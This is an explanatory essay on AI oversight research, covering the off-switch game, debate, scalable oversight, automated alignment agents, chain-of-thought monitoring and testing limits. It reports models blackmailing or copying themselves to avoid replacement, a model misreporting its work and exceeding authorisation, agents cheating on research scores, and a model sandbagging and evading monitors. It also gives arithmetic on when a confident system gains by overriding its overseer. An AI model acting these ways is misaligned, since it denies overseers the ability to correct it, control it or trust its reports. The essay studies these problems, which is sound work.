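Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated creature was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards. When software maximised the score, the creature leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from the better part of a set of human demonstrations, did more of what the designer wanted than the maximisers did in all three tasks. But imitating all the demonstrations worked slightly better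 than quantilizing in two of them. A quantilizer was much better than imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Carey also proved that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee only when the score can greatly overstate how good an action is but can't greatly understate it.

### Limits on optimisation in current training

Developers use a looser version of the same idea. When they train a language model on a reward R, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

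average R − λ × average of log(new probability / old probability).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to an average, it does not cap the probability of any single action. If an action originally had a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it at most once in 10,000 tries on average. A model with the same average drift could take it 38 per cent of the time if it otherwise stayed close to its old behaviour.

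*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that smaller penalties are associated with more reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended task). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent developers still leave the penalty out.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. Ordinary training teaches it to write easy tests. Under the limit, nothing in the second step affects the reward for the first, and an overseer rates the tests themselves instead. The paper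 reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used this method to prevent multi-step cheating by language-model agents, including in a programming task of this kind.

This design is more likely to be adopted than the quantilizer because it lets the agent do each step as well as it can. But the overseer has to recognise a good step. If a superintelligence proposed a step whose value would become clear only ten steps later, an overseer who couldn't see the point would mark it down, and training would steer the system back towards plans that people understand. That would be safer, but people would lose the plans they could not have thought of themselves.

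### The off-switch game

Corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown, would protect people even if the system's goals were somewhat wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets three requirements: people must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, and it must still do its job well while it is running.

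These demands are hard to meet together. If a designer rewards a system for being off, a small reward leaves it with a reason to resist shutdown, while a large one gives it a reason to frighten its operators into switching it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) report in *The Off-Switch Game* that earlier work by Soares and colleagues tried to balance these two incentives, but at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

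Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested building a system that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Such a system could learn from the person's decision to switch it off. They modeled this as a game in which the system can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the system runs a region's ambulances and has a new plan for sending them out. The plan is worth +10 to the public if it suits their needs and −20 if it doesn't, and the system estimates a 0.6 chance that it does. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system defers to an overseer who always judges correctly, only good plans go ahead, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The system therefore does best to let the overseer decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell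 and colleagues proved that, with a perfect overseer, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the system estimates that the action could turn out either well or badly.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer wrongly blocks a good plan or wrongly approves a bad one with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is better than shutting down as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43 per cent, so an overseer only slightly better than a coin flip would be good enough. If the overseer were flipping a coin, the system would do best to switch itself off, which would do no harm.

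The result changes when the system is 99 per cent confident in its plan.

| | 60 per cent confident | 99 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to an overseer with error rate e | 6 − 14e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Deferring is best if e is below | about 43 per cent | about 2 per cent |

At 99 per cent confidence, even a perfect overseer adds only 0.2 to the value of the plan. An overseer who is wrong 1 time in 20 lowers that value, so the system does better by ignoring the overseer.

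### When the system knows more than its overseer

A superintelligence would presumably be very confident about many things, and it would know that its overseers often err on difficult questions. Both give it less reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. A superintelligence might have as little reason to defer to any of its overseers as the car has to defer to the toddler.

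If the system's confidence is justified, overriding the overseer produces better results on average, though people then have no say. But a system with mistaken confidence would do the same calculation and reach the same answer. Overseers most need the switch when the system is confident but wrong, which is when, in the game, it has the least reason to leave the switch working.

Even if overseers make their mistakes mainly when little is at stake, a very confident system can still do better by overriding them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such an overseer as approving a plan of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718… and a larger β means a less reliable overseer. With β = 5, the overseer approves the good ambulance plan 88 per cent of the time and the bad one only 2 per cent of the time. The system that is 60 per cent confident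 still does best by deferring, which is worth about 5.1. For the system that is 99 per cent confident, deferring is worth about 8.7 and acting is worth 9.7. That system would override the overseer, even though the overseer blocks 98 per cent of bad plans, because the overseer also blocks one good plan in eight.

A designer could make the system less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the system more reason to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the switch is the system's only source of information in the game. A real system might disable the switch, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide what to do.

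The game's most important assumption is that the system already wants what the person wants. A system that had learned to pursue high scores would learn nothing useful from the overseer's opinion of an ambulance plan or decision to switch it off, so the game gives it no positive reason to defer. Uncertainty about what people want can make a well-meaning system more cautious, but the system's good intentions have to come from somewhere else.

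Later papers changed the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance decides whether the action is good and the robot knows only the probability that it is, as in the ambulance example. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

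"Non-Archimedean" in its title refers to values that ordinary numbers can't express, where no amount of one good ever adds up to a single unit of another. If obeying a shutdown command had that kind of priority, neither 99 per cent confidence nor a plan worth a million points would justify ignoring it. This would remove the problem in the table. But a system that put obedience before everything else might spend all its time guarding against a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the command, and never send out the ambulances. Developers also train networks by reward and example, and nobody has shown how to give a network such a preference and confirm that it has it.

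### Whether trained models accept limits

Companies rely mainly on training a model to have good character, which is one part of the plan Irving described. There is some evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well this training gets models to accept limits, but all of it concerns systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes an experiment in which a model learned that its developers were about to replace it and secretly copied its code to where the new version would run. It also cites Anthropic's own report on Claude 4, in which the model chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Bengio takes such results as signs of a drive towards self-preservation. They might also come from imitation, since the models were trained on many stories about machines that fight for survival. The difference may not matter much to an operator, because imitated behaviour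 can do the same damage. But testers set up these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

In the security incidents of 2026, which were less artificial, some models refused or stopped while others carried on. Safety training seems to affect behaviour without reliably controlling it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The model was meant to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said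 that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. But it had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

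This is a practical version of the conflict between the demands of corrigibility. Someone who asks an agent to fix a website wants it to keep working after the first error message but stop before using a colleague's password. The ambulance example suggests why training might discourage a model from stopping. At 99 per cent confidence, asking a perfect overseer gains only 0.2 points. If waiting for an answer loses more than that through delays or unfinished tasks, a model trained to get results will learn not to ask.

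Astra also counts against the hope that models will become easier to control as they become more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. A single model can't establish a trend, and OpenAI had not yet found the cause when it announced that it was cancelling the planned launch. The company deserves credit for catching the problem in testing and acting on it.

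## Checking work that people cannot judge

OpenAI's testers could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work because they could check what it had done. With a superintelligence, they might have no way to check. Suppose it delivers a million lines of software to run a national power grid, and the software passes every test the engineers can think of. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to read it all, and could still miss two harmless-looking lines in separate files that together shut down the grid in a rare kind of storm. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who also use the example of a million lines of code in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that people could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it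 honestly.

This also affects training, because a judge who can't see a fault will reward faulty work as much as sound work. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges use AI help to supervise a more capable system.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. Formal proofs can also be hard to find but easier to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like these "crisp" because experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. "Fuzzy" tasks have no such clear criterion, although people do some of them very well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus.

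The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A thirty-year energy strategy is probably one of them. Its results arrive too late to help anyone choose it, nobody can rerun the thirty years with another plan, and a bad strategy can be as persuasive as a good one.

Some of the safety requirements for the grid software can be stated precisely. For example, engineers could prove formally that it never sends more current down a line than the line can carry. But, as with the plan to end poverty, nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as safe.

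### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, each trying to expose the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a software review.

1. The first system submits a large change to a program and claims that it works.
2. The second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
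3. The first system traces the function step by step to defend the value.
4. The second system disputes a single step, where the function relies on a library, a ready-made piece of code.
5. The first system cites the library's documentation.
6. The second system replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.
7. The judge looks up the version in use and decides who wins.

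The judge has checked one small fact without reading the program. Because the winner gets the reward, the first system should learn during training to submit work that survives criticism, and the second should learn to find real faults.

Checking a small fact can settle a very large question because each round can halve the part in dispute. Suppose the first system reports the result of a million-step calculation, and the second disputes it. The first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and the second system says which. After 20 rounds, one step is left (2²⁰ is about a million), and the judge can check it by hand. A trillion-step calculation would take 40 rounds.

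Irving, Christiano and Amodei expressed this as a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A judge who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have reasonably short proofs. If the judge instead watches a perfectly played debate, they can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

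The result is encouraging, but it assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last small question right.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In a debate between two AI systems, a dishonest system can take advantage of an opponent with limited computing power. For example, the first system might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The first system divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but to find out which, the second system would have to factor the number. Common forms of encryption depend on how hard that is. So the second system guesses, probably picks the wrong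 range, and loses the debate even though it was right.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note came up naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An earlier solution made the first system write out its complete argument, with an answer to every plausible criticism. That works, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

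In the newer version, the second system doesn't have to find the flaw. The first system, the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The second, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to pick a part where the estimate is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If the debate ends there, the prover's reward is

s × (t − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the judge finds the part true and 0 if false, and s is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high.

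For the ten ranges, the estimator can assign each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and assign zero chance to all ten containing none. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and claims that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten it gains 0.1, and one time in ten it loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so it can't win by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can withstand a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computing. But their limit on the estimator's computing depends heavily on how the prover divides its claim. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

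They also prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument with 20 steps that all have to hold has ρ = 20, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to 20 per cent.

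The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels at which it divides the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/160,000 for an argument with ρ = 20. Such a small reward could make training very difficult. The method also rejects some true claims because the prover can't find a stable argument for them. Like the drug-pump checker, it loses usefulness before safety, so engineers might have to turn down good grid software.

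These results are mathematical and apply to idealised players. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem, so experts can evidently miss errors in this kind of proof. Three of the six authors later found and fixed the error.

### How large a gap an overseer can handle

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight gets worse as the overseer becomes less capable relative to the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent.

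In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and the overseer picks one. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program that still passes its usual tests, and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

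They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated G beats a player rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A 400-point gap therefore means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. Engels and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. They fitted lines showing how these skills rise with general ability, and used the lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points stronger.

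| Game | Overseer's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other three figures, but it is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by flipping a coin. All four figures also assume that the overseers work in a chain of the best possible length.

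In such a chain, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. A single step then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time (0.76²). With four steps, the chain succeeds 52 per cent of the time. If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds only 9 per cent of the time, and a two-step chain about 6 per cent. A chain can therefore help only if overseers already have an advantage at equal ability.

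These percentages are poor forecasts for a superintelligence. The models tested were far weaker and were only role-playing deception as instructed, and nobody knows how many rating points would separate a superintelligence from its overseers. Engels and colleagues also assume the steps of a chain are independent, though an error in one could carry over into the next. They add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

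In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better but more capable opponents did not. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. Developers could look for forms of oversight that resemble Debate and Wargames, where greater ability mainly helps the overseer.

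### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took a different approach in 2023. They reasoned that a strong model may already know whether a piece of code follows its instructions, so a weak teacher might only need to show it which question to answer. They tested this by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. The weak model labelled examples, with some mistakes, and a much stronger model trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trained on the correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the gap recovered:

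(strong model taught by weak − weak) / (strong model taught correctly − weak).

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the model trained on correct answers scores 90 per cent and the model trained on the weak model's answers scores 75 per cent, the training has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions, even where these differed from its teacher's. The method worked much worse for predicting which answers people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train assistants.

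Burns and colleagues described two ways the experiment may have been too easy. A strong model might find it easier to imitate human mistakes, which are common in its training data, than the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who were already good at these tasks, whereas no one has written text showing superhuman performance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later added mathematical limits, which depend heavily on the quality of the weak teacher. It also warns that a strong model trained too long on the weak teacher's labels will learn the teacher's errors.

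By 2026, AI systems were doing this research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers working with a pair of small models recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which it had not been designed for. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system.

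The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such attempts. It also warned that AIs that do research might eventually produce an "alien science" whose results people can't verify.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

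*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten kinds of failure in small, openly available models.

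| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when a trick disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain needless advantage |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
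| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and started again, sharing results as they went. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five public tests, so it was zero if any test showed no improvement. An agent that closed 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues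 rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's other abilities. For each failure, they also withheld one test from the agents, and they ran a separate audit in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on the secret tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. This exaggerates the difference, because the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The agents could also learn from about 150 attempts, while the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them.

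In the experiment closest to what companies might do with a superintelligence, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how well its method works. The two models were also almost equal in general ability.

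Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover failures that public tests or automated audits can already measure, and may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also say they didn't check whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and measured only a few of the abilities a repair might damage. Some dangerous failures have no test because they are too new or too rare, and others might appear only after an agent has worked for days. A good test score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 security incidents.

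So the study is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs to known faults. It is much weaker evidence for the grid software, where the worry is a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

### When AI systems vouch for one another

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), according to a monitor that ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was therefore relying on a model to catch misconduct by copies of itself. Paul Christiano expects this kind of dependence to grow, and told BetaKit that people will need AI to measure and review other AI systems.

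Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a scenario in which people and a trusted AI agent study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, that agent joins the team and helps to assess its own successor. After several rounds, people's trust in a superintelligence would depend on a series of assessments, the later ones done mostly by AI systems. An early error could then carry over into later assessments, as Irving warned.

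Human review of AI research can fail even if every agent is trying to help. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and the research may eventually depend on ideas that people can't understand.

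Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about 5 per cent. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate doesn't solve this, because existing versions of debate have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that depend on one another.

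In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work because he thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues answer that science often corrects its mistakes only later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. People who wrongly believed that a superintelligence was safe might not get the chance to run another experiment. Carlsmith seems right about single experiments like those in Anthropic's study, but the objection applies to the final judgement about whether all the experiments together justify trust.

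People can test oversight methods before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a problem that experts can judge, and checking whether AI help leads the non-experts to the right answer. They also suggest using research questions that people answered too recently for the agent to have learned the answers in training. Success would be evidence that an oversight method works, but only for questions that some human can answer.

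### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal intentions that are not visible in the finished work. In Anthropic's August study, most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. The submissions alone might have looked like ordinary repeat experiments, but one agent described the process in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

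Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing. The 2.4 per cent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor caught nine in ten cases, the true rate was about 2.7 per cent, but if it caught only three in ten, it was 8 per cent.

OpenAI has relied on the same method, and its researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only while the model does its important thinking in the text and does not adjust the text for its readers.

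OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this evidence was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall, and that the worrying results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors.

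So Astra may well behave better than its predecessor, but people have a weaker way of confirming it. A written plan to cheat is still strong evidence against a model, but people now learn less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. They might learn almost nothing from the reasoning of a superintelligence that could write whatever its readers wanted to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

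Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping that reasoning open to monitoring.

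## How much evidence would justify use

Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can control what it writes, so developers also have to judge a system by what it does. They run it many times and count the failures. If a failure must be extremely rare, they need a very large number of runs to show that it is, and a superintelligence would undermine the assumptions that let them infer a failure rate from those runs.

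### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time people use it, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

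After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 trials less than one time in 20. To claim with the same confidence that a system causes less than one catastrophe per million uses, the tester needs 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

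A catastrophe rate of one in a million uses would still be far too high for a popular product, because an assistant used a million times a day would cause one catastrophe a day on average. The predictor needed a limit of one in 3.65 billion to serve as a guard, and confirming that limit would take about 11 billion runs without a failure.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

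Finding and repairing faults may take too long to make a program reliable enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would not be reliable enough for the aircraft until testers found the 23rd fault, which would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need a long run without failures before they can trust the program again.

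Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean run is worth to someone with no other reason to trust the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. Some software is very reliable, such as telephone switches that were out of service for at most three minutes a year. But people know how reliable such products are because many copies have been in use for years, and using a superintelligence for long enough to learn this would itself be dangerous.

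Unlike aircraft makers, AI companies can copy a system cheaply. If each trial is an eight-hour job, 10,000 copies could finish 3 million trials in 100 days. But somebody has to decide whether each result is a failure. At an hour per result, that would take about 1,700 working years, and more time would not help with work that people can't judge. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether people could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding what counts as a correct answer.

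### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that was trained for long-running tasks and had been used by a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from these failures, and it now recommends that tests match real tasks in kind and length.

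Some real uses cannot be imitated safely. To learn whether a superintelligence would misuse control of a national power grid, testers would have to give it that control, and a failure would then be the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues more generally that nobody can ethically test a system until it fails if the failure could harm a whole civilisation. Real use will therefore offer opportunities for irreversible damage that no test does, and a capable system might notice the difference.

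The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during operation, testers have to measure it separately for each stage, which takes even more trials. An agent that has worked for three weeks and built up its own notes is in a different state from one that started an hour ago. Developers also replace their models quickly, and a clean record for one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

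### Whether models recognise tests

The most important assumption is that testing doesn't change how the system behaves. AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, which aircraft software lacks.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including casual conversations and programming sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the user had a real problem to solve. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest,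 at 0.76. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. The style of the model in a record also affected the results, because every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more lifelike. The scores are therefore approximate, but well above chance. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the study.

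Models' written answers rarely show awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, it found a signal that separated test questions from ordinary chat with a score above 0.7 in the best layer of the network. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The signal may partly reflect the different subjects of test questions and ordinary chat. Still, the results suggest that developers can't measure awareness just by reading what a model writes.

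Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. In about 29 per cent of the conversations in one set of audits, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to *Section 4a*, a summary by hugobowne. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words.

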